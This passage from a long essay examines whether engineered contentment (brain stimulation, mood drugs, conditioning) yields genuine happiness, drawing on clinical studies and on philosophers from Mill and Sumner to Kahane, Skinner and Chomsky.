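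Berridge and his colleague Morten Kringelbach have therefore suggested that many famous "pleasure electrodes" did not produce pleasure. The narcoleptic man's impatience and the pain patient's pleas fit this reading well. B-19's case fits it less well, unless we discount the euphoria that Moan and Heath say he reported. The facial test also has limits, since it measures a rat's reaction to a taste and not its general contentment. But it is enough to cast doubt on whether Smart's electrode operator would be blissful, since he might spend his evenings at the switch because he could not stop wanting to press it.

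### The man who asked to be a little happier

Some electrodes clearly make people feel good. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons permanently implant electrodes in the brain and run a wire under the skin to a battery near the collarbone. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and sometimes for psychiatric conditions that nothing else has helped. *What's in a "smile?"* reports that one woman with an electrode near the nucleus accumbens broke into a half smile and became euphoric each time doctors turned on the current, and that the effect ended when they turned it off.

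Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety whose doctors could adjust his happiness by changing the voltage of electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. The electrodes had already relieved many of his symptoms. When the battery needed changing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt his happiness was 2 and his anxiety 8, and at 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

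They settled on 3 volts, where both feelings were about normal. The next day, before going home, the patient asked Synofzik to raise the voltage because he wanted to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need their moods to vary so that good events can feel good. The man accepted this, came to a few checkups, and then stopped coming.

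Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in 2012. They saw nothing necessarily wrong with using stimulation to raise someone's happiness, but objected that nobody had shown it would benefit the person, that it could do harm, and that it was expensive. Nautilus puts the equipment at $20,000 and the operation and hospital care at another $50,000 to $100,000. The three also argued that doctors need not go beyond established therapeutic levels on request, since patients do not set their own pacemakers. Frank's reply is a good one: few people know how their heartbeat should be regulated, but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

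The stronger reason for caution is that the 10 lasted only minutes. Nobody knows whether it would have lasted a month, or how he would have lived during that time. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) describes a man who felt ecstatic as soon as his doctors switched on an additional contact during a test. He also paced about the room, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. His score for negative mood fell from 43 to −4, then returned to 46 when they restored his usual settings. Doctors would call this a symptom of mania, and few people would choose to live with someone in that state.

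Specialists disagree about whether patients would keep asking for more stimulation. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for severe depression, expects that people with electrodes in the reward system would demand more and more current. Schlaepfer, who stimulates part of that system, told Frank that he had never seen hypomania, a milder form of mania, in those patients. He said that too much current at worst made them tingle as if they had drunk too much coffee. His patients are evidence against the idea that people always want more, although they are depressed and closely supervised.

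Mayberg targets a different area, which becomes active when people feel sad. Her first patient, in 2003, suddenly felt calm and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring, but the feeling ended when the current stopped. Lasting recovery came gradually in her patients and did not feel like euphoria. She says she brings people "from minus 10 to 0" and leaves the rest to them. In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (2023), raising the voltage shifted a brain signal associated with recovery but did not reliably change patients' depression scores a week later.

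It is also uncertain how well deep brain stimulation works. In 2017, Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published a trial of 90 people with severe depression. Within six months, 20 per cent of those receiving stimulation had responded, compared with 17 per cent of those whose implants were switched off. About half had responded after two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, so there was no comparison group.

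### Why pleasure drugs wear off

A drug like soma would be much easier to provide than an operation, but people have used pleasure drugs for thousands of years without finding one that keeps working. With repeated use, the brain adjusts to a drug and the same dose has less effect, which is called tolerance. Rebound occurs when someone stops taking the drug while the brain is still adjusted to it. Heavy drinkers, for example, often become anxious and sleepless when they stop, because their brains are still counteracting a sedative that is no longer present.

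The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a general theory of this kind in 1974. In a simplified form, mood is

m = b + d − c,

where b is a person's usual mood, d is the drug's direct effect and c is the brain's counter-effect, which grows with use. Suppose b is 6 and the drug adds 3. On the first day c is zero and mood is 9. After some months c has risen to 2.5, so mood is only 6.5. If the person then stops, d falls to zero at once while c takes time to fade, and mood drops to 3.5. She now needs the drug to feel almost normal. The World State's citizens take soma for years and never have this problem, which is probably the least realistic thing about it.

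Tolerance does not always develop, however. *Heroin and its metabolites* describes experiments in which morphine made brain stimulation more rewarding to rats, an effect that did not weaken over several weeks of rising, intermittent doses. A drug can lose one effect and keep another, and the timing of doses matters. Olds's rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus were also as keen for stimulation after months as they were at the start.

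### What antidepressants do

Doctors have tested antidepressants for long-term use more thoroughly than any other mood drug. In a 2018 analysis in The Lancet, Andrea Cipriani and colleagues combined 522 trials of 21 antidepressants, with 116,477 participants. All 21 drugs beat a placebo, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average patient on the drug would do better than about 62 per cent of patients on a placebo, compared with 50 per cent if the drug had no effect. Most of the trials lasted only about eight weeks.

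A later analysis by Marc Stone and colleagues (2022) found similar results, using the individual records of 73,388 patients in antidepressant trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. Depression scores fell by 9.8 points on the drugs and 8.0 on placebos, on a scale from 0 to 52. The average difference was small, but responses varied widely, and the researchers estimated that about 15 per cent of patients improve substantially because of the drug itself.

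The benefit can also last. Gemma Lewis and colleagues (2021) followed 478 British patients who had been taking antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. Over a year, 39 per cent of those who kept taking the drugs relapsed, compared with 56 per cent of those who switched gradually to a placebo. Withdrawal symptoms, which can look like depression, may account for some of that gap.

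But antidepressants may not make a contented person happier. Dimitris Repantis and colleagues reviewed trials in healthy volunteers in 2009 and found no consistent evidence that the drugs improved their mood. We should expect this if antidepressants mostly correct something that has gone wrong. A government that gave them to everyone would help some people with undiagnosed depression and cause mainly side effects in everyone else.

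One of those side effects, emotional blunting, is almost the reverse of soma's effect. In a survey by Guy Goodwin and colleagues (2017), 46 per cent of patients taking antidepressants said their emotions felt blunted. Depression itself can blunt emotions, so the drugs may not have been the cause. But Christelle Langley and colleagues (2023) gave healthy volunteers either escitalopram, a common antidepressant, or a placebo for at least three weeks, and those on the drug became less responsive to reward in a learning task. Such a drug might have satisfied Mustapha Mond, who wanted people to be free of strong feeling, but not someone trying to maximize felt happiness.

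The imaginary drug that was valued at £6.5 billion in the earlier appraisal raised life satisfaction by half a point on a 0 to 10 scale. Answers on that scale typically have a standard deviation of around two points, so the effect would be about a quarter of a standard deviation. Antidepressants have a similar effect in depressed patients, though it is measured on a different scale. The assumed effect was therefore quite modest, but it was fanciful to assume that a million people would all get it.

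### Faster drugs

Ketamine, an anaesthetic, can lift severe depression within hours. The US Food and Drug Administration approved esketamine, a nasal spray made from one form of it, in 2019 for use alongside an antidepressant, and in January 2025 for use on its own when at least two other drugs have failed. In the trial that supported the 2025 approval, patients on esketamine improved after four weeks by 5 to 7 points more, on a scale from 0 to 60, than those on a placebo. But patients have to keep taking it, usually every week or two after the first two months. They must also stay in a clinic for two hours after each dose, because it can cause sedation and a feeling of detachment. In an earlier trial of people who had recovered on esketamine, 45 per cent of those switched to a placebo relapsed, compared with 27 per cent of those who stayed on it.

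Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, appeals to researchers because one or two doses might work for months. In a trial published in 2022, Goodwin and colleagues gave a single dose to patients with treatment-resistant depression. After three weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.6 points more in those on 25 milligrams than in those on 1 milligram. By twelve weeks, only 20 per cent of the higher-dose group had a lasting response, compared with 10 per cent of the lower-dose group. In June 2025 the company Compass Pathways announced the first results from a larger trial, with 258 participants. The advantage over a placebo after six weeks was 3.6 points, about half as large as in the first trial.

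Even that figure may be too high. People can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so those who get the placebo may be disappointed and those who get the drug may expect to recover. Like almost all antidepressant trials, these trials used a scale on which the best possible score means having no symptoms. Even if a treatment brought everyone to that score, we would not know whether it could make a happy person happier.

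### Does everyone have a happiness set point?

Perhaps drugs wear off because people have a set point, a level of happiness to which they return after good or bad fortune. The best-known evidence is a 1996 study of twins in Minnesota by David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who measured happiness in the same people twice, up to ten years apart. People's later scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with their own earlier scores and about 0.40 with their identical twin's earlier scores. Lykken and Tellegen divided 0.40 by 0.50 and concluded that about 80 per cent of the stable part of happiness is inherited. They remarked that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller, but Lykken later took this back.

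He was right to take it back. The 80 per cent is the heritability of only the stable part of happiness, and larger reviews put the heritability of well-being as a whole nearer to 35 or 40 per cent. People also do not always return to their earlier level of happiness. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener (2005) followed Germans for 17 years and found that life satisfaction had changed significantly for about a quarter of them by the end. Richard Lucas (2007) found that people who became disabled were less satisfied for years afterwards, with little sign of recovery.

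We also can't infer from heritability what a new treatment could do. Short-sightedness runs strongly in families, and glasses correct it. A set point that no drug could change would count against soma. But if changes in circumstances, such as better jobs and parks, could not make people happier for long, and a drug that acted on the biology of the set point could, step 3 would be true and the Brave New World objection would be stronger.

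Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, is the best evidence that such biology exists. Doctors noticed her in her mid-sixties, when she needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that is normally very painful. Abdella Habib and colleagues reported in 2019 that she had never needed painkillers after surgery, often burned herself without noticing until she smelled it, and had a badly worn hip that did not hurt. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

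The researchers found a common variant of the gene FAAH in her DNA, and a small deletion in a neighbouring stretch that they named FAAH-OUT. FAAH codes for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained nearly twice the usual amount of anandamide. In 2023 Hajar Mikaeili and colleagues reported that the deletion reduces the activity of FAAH, and that the activity of many other genes is also altered in her cells, including some linked to mood and wound healing.

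Cameron has apparently been free of anxiety her whole life, with no tolerance or rebound. She taught, married and raised children. Her case is hard to reconcile with the idea that a human brain must always return to an average mood. But she is one person, and the questionnaires show that she lacks distress, not how much pleasure she feels. She also forgets words mid-sentence, mislays her keys, and has been burned because she didn't feel the pain that would have warned her.

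No pill has yet reproduced the effects of Cameron's mutation. Drug companies developed chemicals that block the FAAH enzyme long before her case was known. In a 2012 trial, Pfizer's version shut down nearly all of the enzyme's activity in people with arthritic knees but relieved their pain no better than a placebo. In 2016, another company's version killed a healthy volunteer in the French city of Rennes and put five others in hospital, possibly because it also acted on other targets. Cameron's brain developed with the mutation, and changing the same enzyme in an adult may have a different effect.

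### How far away soma is

Nothing available today comes close to soma. The drugs and brain stimulation that make healthy people feel wonderful, such as heroin, amphetamines or a 4-volt current in the right part of the brain, either lose their effect, produce craving or have no record of safe use over years. The treatments that people can take for years mainly relieve illness, and their benefits are modest on average. Step 3 is therefore false as a claim about present technology. A government that wanted happier citizens would do better to treat people with depression than to drug everyone else.

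Many of the obstacles look temporary. Surgery will get cheaper and electrodes more precise, and researchers who can tell liking from wanting will at least know which one they are producing. Tolerance is a serious problem with current drugs, but Cameron's case suggests that feeling calm does not have to lead to it. To prove that a drug was safe, researchers would have to follow healthy people for many years and look for changes that those people might not notice or mind.

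The obstacle most likely to be permanent is that feelings are useful. Pain makes most people, unlike Cameron, take a hand off a hot stove, and boredom or grief makes them notice that something in their lives needs attention. A drug that fixed everyone's mood at 10 would remove those signals, however well designed it was. A drug that raised people's usual mood by a point or two and still let it rise and fall would keep most of them. Nothing in the biology rules out such a drug, and it would be much harder to object to than the World State's soma.

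## What separates genuine from induced satisfaction?

The happiness that soma gives is a real feeling, and a mild soma could leave its users fully aware of the facts of their lives. Critics of soma, who often say that this happiness isn't real, therefore need another way to tell genuine from induced satisfaction. Satisfaction is induced when someone produces it by acting directly on a person's brain, beliefs or wants, without improving the life the person is satisfied with.

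Consider four people who would all rate their lives 9 out of 10:

- A woman takes mild soma every morning. She chose it freely and knows what it does, and her job and friendships are no better than before.
- A man with work he likes and a loving family woke in despair for years, until an antidepressant lifted his depression.
- A husband delights in his marriage and has no idea that his wife has never loved him.
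- A factory worker loves minding one machine all day, because the state conditioned him from infancy to love it.

The definition covers all of them, including the man with depression, because the antidepressant changed his brain and not his work or family. Yet hardly anyone would group him with the others. A good account has to either explain how he differs from them or treat his case the same way.

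### Better and worse pleasures

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some pleasures are higher in kind than others. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. He expected such judges to choose the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling over those of the body. Mustapha Mond is close to an ideal judge, since he knows both *Othello* and the feelies and thinks *Othello* is better.

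If soma gives only a warm glow, Mill can call it a lower pleasure. But he ranks pleasures by kind, not by cause, so a pill that made an evening with Shakespeare more enjoyable would increase a higher pleasure. The hardest case for him is a pill that gives people a physicist's thrill of understanding when they have understood nothing. Mill could reply that this thrill is not an intellectual pleasure because they did no intellectual work, but then the work matters as well as the quality of the pleasure.

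Mill's test also has a problem with judges who disagree with him. Suppose most people who had tried both soma and Shakespeare chose soma. Mill says that people who sink into lower pleasures have usually lost their capacity for higher ones, a capacity he compares to a tender plant. That may be true of many addicts, but if he says it of every judge who chooses soma, no result can count against his view.

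Fred Feldman grades pleasures by what they are about. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), he treats pleasure as an attitude, such as being pleased that your daughter has recovered. He develops one theory on which pleasure in something true is worth more, and another on which a pleasure is worth more if its object deserves to be enjoyed.

Suppose, using weights invented for illustration, that pleasure in something false counts for a tenth of its amount and pleasure in something undeserving counts for half.

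- **The deceived husband** takes 50 units of pleasure a week in being loved and 20 in his garden. Bentham would count 70. Adjusted for truth, the total is 50 × 0.1 + 20 = 25.
- **His neighbour** takes 30 units in a duller but honest marriage and 20 in his own garden. His total is 50 on either count, so he is better off than the husband although he feels less pleasure.
- **The soma user** used to take 40 units in her friends and work, and the drug raises this to 60. Her friends and work are real, so the truth-adjusted total is also 60. If 10 of the extra units are delight in trivial things, the desert-adjusted total is 50 + 10 × 0.5 = 55.

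She is better off with soma on both theories. As long as the weights are positive and she keeps her other pleasures, extra pleasure can't make her worse off. Feldman can therefore count soma as less beneficial, but can't easily count it as harmful.

Weighting by truth also gives some odd results. A child's delight on Christmas Eve depends on a false belief about who brings the presents, but few parents would think it worth only a tenth as much as delight in something true. Weighting by desert handles some cases better. Johns and Ormerod point out that ethnic cleansing might well make people happier if they dislike living near a different ethnic group. These people are pleased about something true, so only the desert theory discounts their pleasure. But anyone applying that theory would also have to decide how much pleasure everything else deserves, including symphonies and stamp collections.

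### Satisfaction of one's own

The philosopher L. W. Sumner tries to avoid ranking pleasures. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that well-being consists in authentic happiness. By happiness he means roughly being satisfied with one's life, in both feeling and judgement. That happiness is authentic when the person is informed about their circumstances and their satisfaction rests on values that are their own.

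Sumner does not require every belief to be true. A missing fact matters only if learning it would change how the person feels about their life. The husband's happiness is therefore inauthentic if the truth would devastate him, but not if he would honestly shrug. Conditioning fails the other requirement, because it gives people values that aren't their own. (The difficulty is that everyone gets their first values from somebody else.)

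The soma user seems to pass both tests, since she knows the facts and chose the drug for her own reasons. But a strong enough soma would keep her cheerful whatever she learned, so no missing fact could count against her happiness. Stronger drugs would therefore make the information test easier to pass. To prevent this, Sumner would have to ask how she would react to the facts without the drug.

The hardest case for Sumner is a truth that would upset someone but doesn't seem to make his life worse. Suppose an old man has been content for decades and would be crushed to learn that his long-dead father had despised him. Sumner seems to have to discount those decades, because the truth would change how the man feels about his life. It is more natural to say that the earlier years went well and that the news would spoil the remaining ones.

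In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), Daniel Haybron keeps Sumner's two requirements and adds that happiness should express who the person is. He takes happiness to be someone's overall emotional condition, including their moods and how readily they fall into them. He thinks part of well-being is fulfilling one's own emotional nature. A solitary man, for example, might be happy as a lighthouse keeper but unhappy on a sales team that most people would enjoy. Haybron also thinks happiness is more authentic when it comes from a richer way of living.

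This gives Haybron a clearer objection to soma. The woman's cheerfulness comes from a tablet and would be much the same in anyone who took it, so it expresses little about her. But the objection assumes we can tell what a person's emotional nature is. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a hard case, a patient he called Tess, who had been unhappy since childhood and became confident and outgoing on Prozac. When she relapsed some months after stopping the drug, she told him she was not herself.

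Judging by Tess's history, a drug produced her confident self, but she said it let her be herself for the first time. Haybron could accept her account, though a contented soma user might say the same thing. He could instead rely on her temperament before treatment, but then depression might count as part of her nature.

### Feelings that answer to reasons

In *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane asks whether a feeling suits the situation, leaving aside the question of a true self. He distinguishes hedonic reasons, which are reasons to make people feel as good as possible, from affective reasons, which are reasons to feel a particular way because of what has happened. A loss, for example, is a reason to feel grief. There can be reasons for feelings even though we don't choose them, just as there are for beliefs. Feelings also matter apart from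 what they make us do, so a dying woman can have reason to feel affection or regret even if she will never act on it.

The two kinds of reason conflict when someone we love dies, because grief is fitting but very painful. Kahane thinks we then give affective reasons priority, since few people would approve of preventing the grief by taking a nice holiday. He applies this to a man who has lost his job or is going through a bitter break-up. It seems wrong for the man to take a pill that removes his misery if it is in proportion to his troubles, but he has strong reasons to take one if the misery is much deeper or longer than they warrant.

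On this account, a mood drug can go wrong in two ways. It can make people feel good when they should feel bad. Or people may have good reason to be happy, but feel happy because of the drug rather than for that reason. Kahane compares the second case to a man whose upbringing makes it impossible for him to accept the evidence for evolution. A pill could give him the true belief, but he would not hold it because of the evidence. That would still be better than not having the belief, and a fitting mood from a pill can likewise be better than none.

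Kahane favours mood drugs for many people. He thinks preventing evil usually comes first when we act, but good things should get more weight in how we feel. He also argues that our moods don't follow reasons closely to begin with, because they depend on genes and because people adapt to almost everything.

His evidence for adaptation is weaker than he suggests, because a sizeable minority of participants in the German study he cites, by Fujita and Diener, did change. But the influence of genes is enough for his argument, since a pessimist may have been born that way. His claim about giving priority to good things is harder to assess, because he offers little support for it beyond how it seems to him.

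Kahane's hardest case is a mother whose child has been killed. Her grief may be fully in proportion and still destroy her. In a footnote, he allows that there may be a level of suffering beyond which affective reasons lose their priority. This is sensible, but it means that enough pain can justify an unfitting mood. He also leaves open whether fitting feelings make a person's own life go better, so someone could accept his account of grief and still think the mother would be better off cheerful.

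### Comparing the verdicts

These philosophers did not discuss exactly these four people, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from their accounts. "Discounted" means the satisfaction adds less to well-being than its amount suggests. Kahane's verdicts are about whether a feeling is fitting, not about well-being.

| Account | Soma user | Treated patient | Deceived husband | Conditioned worker |
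|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Lower pleasure, if only a glow | Counts | Counts | Lower pleasure |
| Sumner | Counts, if she would endorse it off the drug | Counts | Discounted, if the truth would upset him | Discounted |
| Feldman (truth) | Counts | Counts | Heavily discounted | Counts |
| Feldman (desert) | Discounted where trivial things delight her | Counts | Counts, if being loved deserves pleasure | Discounted, if the work is worthless |
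| Haybron | Discounted | Counts, if the drug frees his own temperament | Discounted | Discounted |
| Kahane | Unfitting, if it exceeds what her life warrants | Fitting | Unfitting, though he is not to blame | Unfitting, if the work gives no reason for joy |

On every account, the patient's satisfaction is genuine, assuming his depression was not part of who he was. The accounts differ most on the soma user, whose case matters most for policy. A critic of engineered contentment would probably like to accept the patient's satisfaction and discount everyone else's. Haybron's account comes closest to allowing this, but it requires a reliable way to identify a person's true nature, and Tess's case suggests we may not have one.

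### Why does the patient's pill seem different?

If it doesn't matter that the depressed man's contentment came from a pill, it is hard to see why it should matter that the soma user's did. The best reply is that a mood should be judged by whether it responds to the person's life, not by its origin. Kahane points out that a mood is a general orientation rather than a reaction to one event, so a drug that changes it may make it easier to notice and appreciate good things. The pill let the depressed man enjoy his family again, and he would presumably still grieve if one of them died.

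On this reply, the fault in both severe depression and strong soma is that good and bad events make too little difference to how the person feels. That seems right as common sense about moods, but it has two awkward consequences. Some real patients would fail the test because their emotions feel blunted on the drug, and a mild soma that let moods rise and fall would pass.

Some critics want a stricter standard. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, worried that drugs developed for depression could brighten the mood of nearly anyone. Kahane quotes its 2003 report, which held that satisfaction should come from "deeds and loves and lives worthy of such self-satisfaction". The patient meets this standard because his life was already good. A depressed man with a dull job and no friends might not meet it, but few doctors would refuse to treat him for that reason.

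### Is "authentic" a disguised ideal?

Samuel Brittan complains that followers of Aristotle build an ideal of life into the word "happy". The same complaint applies to "authentic", though more to some accounts than to others. Feldman's desert theory needs a ranking of things worth enjoying, and Haybron thinks a richer life makes happiness more authentic. The complaint applies less to Sumner, because he thinks which facts matter depends on each person's own reactions. But he still counts a conditioned worker's contentment for less, even if the worker would not mind having been conditioned.

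Defenders can reply that Bentham has an ideal too, since he thinks only how people feel matters. They can also argue for their own ideals openly, as Brittan wanted. Kahane accepts that disagreement over mood drugs is a moral debate about what our emotional lives should be like. But defenders can't win the argument by definition unless people already use "happy" to mean more than a state of mind.

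### Do people call a deluded or wicked person happy?

Most psychologists define happiness as frequent good feelings, few bad ones and high life satisfaction. Haybron ran informal surveys for several years to see whether ordinary speakers agree. He summarized the results in a blog post, *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, and concluded that "happy" mainly describes a state of mind, while "happy life" means something closer to well-being.

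Other studies suggest that moral judgements also affect the answer. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (2011), Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe described Maria, a woman who enjoys her days and wouldn't change anything. Readers were more willing to call her happy if she had a loving family and good friends than if she cared only about parties and status. But when Maria felt terrible, they thought her equally unhappy in either life. The researchers found a similar contrast between love and lust. Readers were less willing to say that a woman loved a cruel boyfriend than a kind one, but about equally willing to say that she lusted after him.

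Phillips, Nyholm and Liao, in *The Good in Happiness* (2014), gave each of 182 students one of two stories about a doctor who finds his work upsetting but deeply fulfilling. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that he was happy averaged 4.63 when he worked for the Red Cross and 3.54 when he worked in a Nazi death camp. The students may have imagined the doctor feeling differently in the two stories, so the researchers ran several more studies, one of which is relevant to the case of the deceived husband.

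In that study, a nurse called Sarah loves her life and gives sick children something that tastes like candy. In some versions she believes it is medicine, and in others she knows it is pesticide. Ten years after her death, scientists discover whether it helped the children or made them sicker.

Readers thought Sarah was happier when she meant to help the children than when she meant to poison them. Their agreement that she was happy averaged 6.67 in the first case and 5.83 or 5.38 in the second (the paper gives both figures). Whether she actually helped the children made no significant difference to these ratings, but it did affect how much a separate group agreed that she had lived a good life. When Sarah meant to help, that group's agreement averaged 6.00 if she succeeded and 4.57 if she unknowingly did harm.

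On this evidence, people can call the deceived husband happy and still think his life is going badly. The comparison isn't perfect, because some readers may have taken "a good life" to mean a morally good one, and Sarah's mistake hurt children, whereas the husband's hurts nobody else.

In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues then tested other explanations for why people rate wicked characters as less happy. Researchers who study happiness showed this effect as much as everyone else. Readers agreed almost equally that good and bad characters "felt good" (6.60 and 6.57 on average), but they agreed less that the bad characters were "happy" (5.87, compared with 6.59 for the good ones). Once readers knew that a character felt good, poverty or a bad job no longer affected how happy they rated the character, but wickedness still did.

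Phillips and colleagues conclude that morality is part of the ordinary concept of happiness, but one of their results fits this poorly. Readers rated a violent white supremacist (5.74) happier than a shallow liar (5.23), although they thought the supremacist's life was much worse. The researchers suggest that a sense of meaning may be what matters, but they didn't test this.

*Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023), a draft paper, reanalyzes the 2017 research and gives a simpler explanation. Two-thirds of the people who had read about both a good and a bad character rated the two equally happy, so a minority produced the average difference. Many in that minority explained that the bad character must be mentally ill or secretly tormented. They seem to have doubted that he felt as good as described.

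The character closest to a soma user was a school janitor who stole from students to buy alcohol. One happiness researcher doubted that he was truly happy, because many addicts say they are happy but, once sober, say they were fooling themselves. This doubt is about how the janitor feels, so it gives no reason to deny that a drug user who really did feel good would be happy.

Kneer and Haybron then wrote new stories in which the character's society accepted cruelty, so that readers would have less reason to suspect hidden distress. One compared a cheerful slave owner with a cheerful doctor, and another a ruthless warrior with a merciful trader. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters equally happy. About the same share said that when they call someone happy, they mean only that the person has a positive state of mind.

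Kneer and Haybron's other work is a bigger problem for theories of authenticity. In *Happiness and well-being* (2024), they found that whether people described someone as "happy", "doing well" or even having a "good life" depended far more on that person's psychological state than on external conditions. This fits the experience-machine studies, in which many people would trade reality for enough pleasure.

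The experiments give Brittan a good answer to anyone who says soma users are not "really" happy. Most people would probably call them happy, so a critic has to argue that this happiness is worth less than other happiness. The experiments don't tell us what makes a life go well, because people can be wrong about that.

### What an authority would have to measure

The Happier Lives Institute gives the standard survey question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" All four people would answer 9. A sceptic may disagree, but a government shouldn't ignore a difference just because its surveys can't detect it. When a doctor can't identify a patient's infection with a thermometer, she orders another test. The accounts call for very different tests, though, and some would be hard to carry out or alarming.

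A ministry that followed Mill would need to find judges who knew both higher and lower pleasures well, and record which they chose. It could then survey how much of each kind the public enjoyed. It would also need a way to check whether a judge had lost the capacity for higher pleasures without inferring this from the judge's choice.

To follow Sumner, officials would have to find out what people didn't know about their own lives and where their values came from. To score the deceived husband, they would have to discover that his wife didn't love him, then either tell him or secretly lower his score. It would be less intrusive to ask everyone in advance whether they would want to know such a thing. That would give a rough average for the population but would not identify the people whose happiness depended on a lie.

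To apply Feldman's theories, researchers would have to ask people what they were pleased about as well as how pleased they were. They could check whether some of those things were true, but they could not observe how much pleasure something like a stamp collection deserves. Johns and Ormerod say that deciding which happiness evidence is acceptable will always be "a political and moral call", and officials using Feldman's theories would have to make such a call for every kind of pleasure.

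Applying Haybron's account would require records of people's moods and temperaments over many years, ideally starting before they took any drug. Even then, officials would have to decide whether someone like Tess was more herself before or after the treatment.

Kahane's account would be the easiest to begin measuring. Volunteers could record their moods and the day's events on their phones, and researchers could see how closely the two moved together. A weak link might be a sign of either severe depression or heavy soma use. But a mood can rise and fall with events and still be too high or too low. To judge that, an official would have to decide, for example, how sad a widow should be and for how long.

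## Is it worse to condition people than to drug them?

A happiness ministry would find nothing wrong with the conditioned factory worker. He rates his life 9 out of 10, he has no false beliefs about it, and his moods respond to events, so his day is ruined when his machine breaks down. Many people would still find his case more disturbing than that of the woman who takes mild soma before work, though it is surprisingly hard to say why.

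### Feelings, wants and people

Suppose a hospital cleaner hates working nights. Her employer could give her a pill that keeps her cheerful until morning. The pill changes how she feels, but she still wants a day job and can decide that the pill is a poor substitute for one. Her employer could instead train her, by reward and repetition, until she wants to work nights, or breed cleaners who could never want anything else. The World State does all of this. Soma changes feelings, the sirens and the electric floor change wants, and the shortage of oxygen in the bottles determines what kind of person an Epsilon will be.

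People who take a mood drug can judge it by the wants they had before, but people whose wants have changed will judge the change by their new wants and usually approve. This is why Samuel Brittan could not object to the World State by appealing to freedom, which its citizens do not miss. Any objection that starts from what the citizens want will fail in the same way.

The Epsilons are a harder case still, because Bokanovsky's Process turns one egg into dozens of people, nearly all of whom would never have existed without it. An embryo starved of oxygen might otherwise have grown up cleverer, but a twin would probably not have existed if the state had left the egg alone. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A critic can't easily say the process made the twin worse off, and has to argue that the state was wrong to make people for its own use, or that it should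 have made different people with better lives.

The method matters less than what it changes, so the question is whether it is worse to change what people want than to change how they feel. Heroin, though a drug, creates a powerful want, while a lullaby is a kind of training that may only calm a baby for an hour.

### Skinner's case for planning

The best-known defender of designing people's behaviour was B. F. Skinner, a Harvard psychologist who studied how rewards shape what animals do. He made his case in the novel *Walden Two* (1948) and in later non-fiction. In the novel, Frazier, the founder of an imaginary community, tells visitors that society has always moulded its members, beginning when they are too young to resist. He thinks it has done this badly because nobody has tested the methods.

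In Walden Two, the staff give children of three or four a lollipop dusted with sugar, so that a single lick will show, and promise that they may eat it later if they haven't licked it. The children learn to put it out of sight and to notice that they feel better. Later they wear the lollipops round their necks for hours. In another lesson, children come home tired and hungry from a long walk and have to stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. At first they may joke and sing, but in later stages of the training they must keep silent. A coin toss then decides which half eats and which half waits another five minutes. The children complete all their ethical training by the age of six.

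Castle, a sceptical visitor, calls this sadistic tyranny. Frazier answers that ordinary childhood is full of worse frustrations, which come at random and defeat most people, while his children escape envy and discouragement. When Castle says that Frazier has taken the mainspring out of the watch, Frazier replies that this is an experimental question and that Castle has the wrong answer. But the narrator suspects that Frazier has not established the value of most of these practices by experiment, and could hardly have done so in ten years.

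In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) argues in his own voice that defenders of freedom taught people to resist whips and prisons but never dealt with control that nobody resists. A government that raises taxes may lose an election, but it can take the same money from willing players by running a lottery. Everyone would protest if a state forced prisoners into dangerous drug trials, but Skinner doubts that prisoners are free when they volunteer in exchange for shorter sentences. He quotes Voltaire, who said that he was free when he could do what he wanted, but admitted that he could not help wanting it.

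Skinner saw this danger. He wrote that a system of slavery designed so well that it does not breed revolt "is the real threat", and he thought Rousseau trusted too much in teachers' benevolence. But he objected to such slavery because it exploits the slaves and so hurts them in the end. If a Delta never suffers from the loss of roses, this objection doesn't apply to the Delta's conditioning.

Skinner says in the book's eighth chapter that the problem is to design a world that the people living in it will like, whatever people today may think of it (reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022). This standard gives a designer almost no guidance, though it sounds democratic. Designers who can change what people like can get them to like many different worlds, including Mustapha Mond's. Time asked in *Skinner's Utopia* (1971) who decides what counts as pleasure or reward when people can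 be manipulated without limit.

### Chomsky's reply

In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971), the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the claim that all influence is control. Skinner held that when we seem to leave a choice to someone, we only hand control to another part of their surroundings. He considered persuasion a weak form of control, in which we point people to stimuli associated with good consequences. In his laboratory, a reinforcer is a consequence that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it just did, as food does for a hungry rat.

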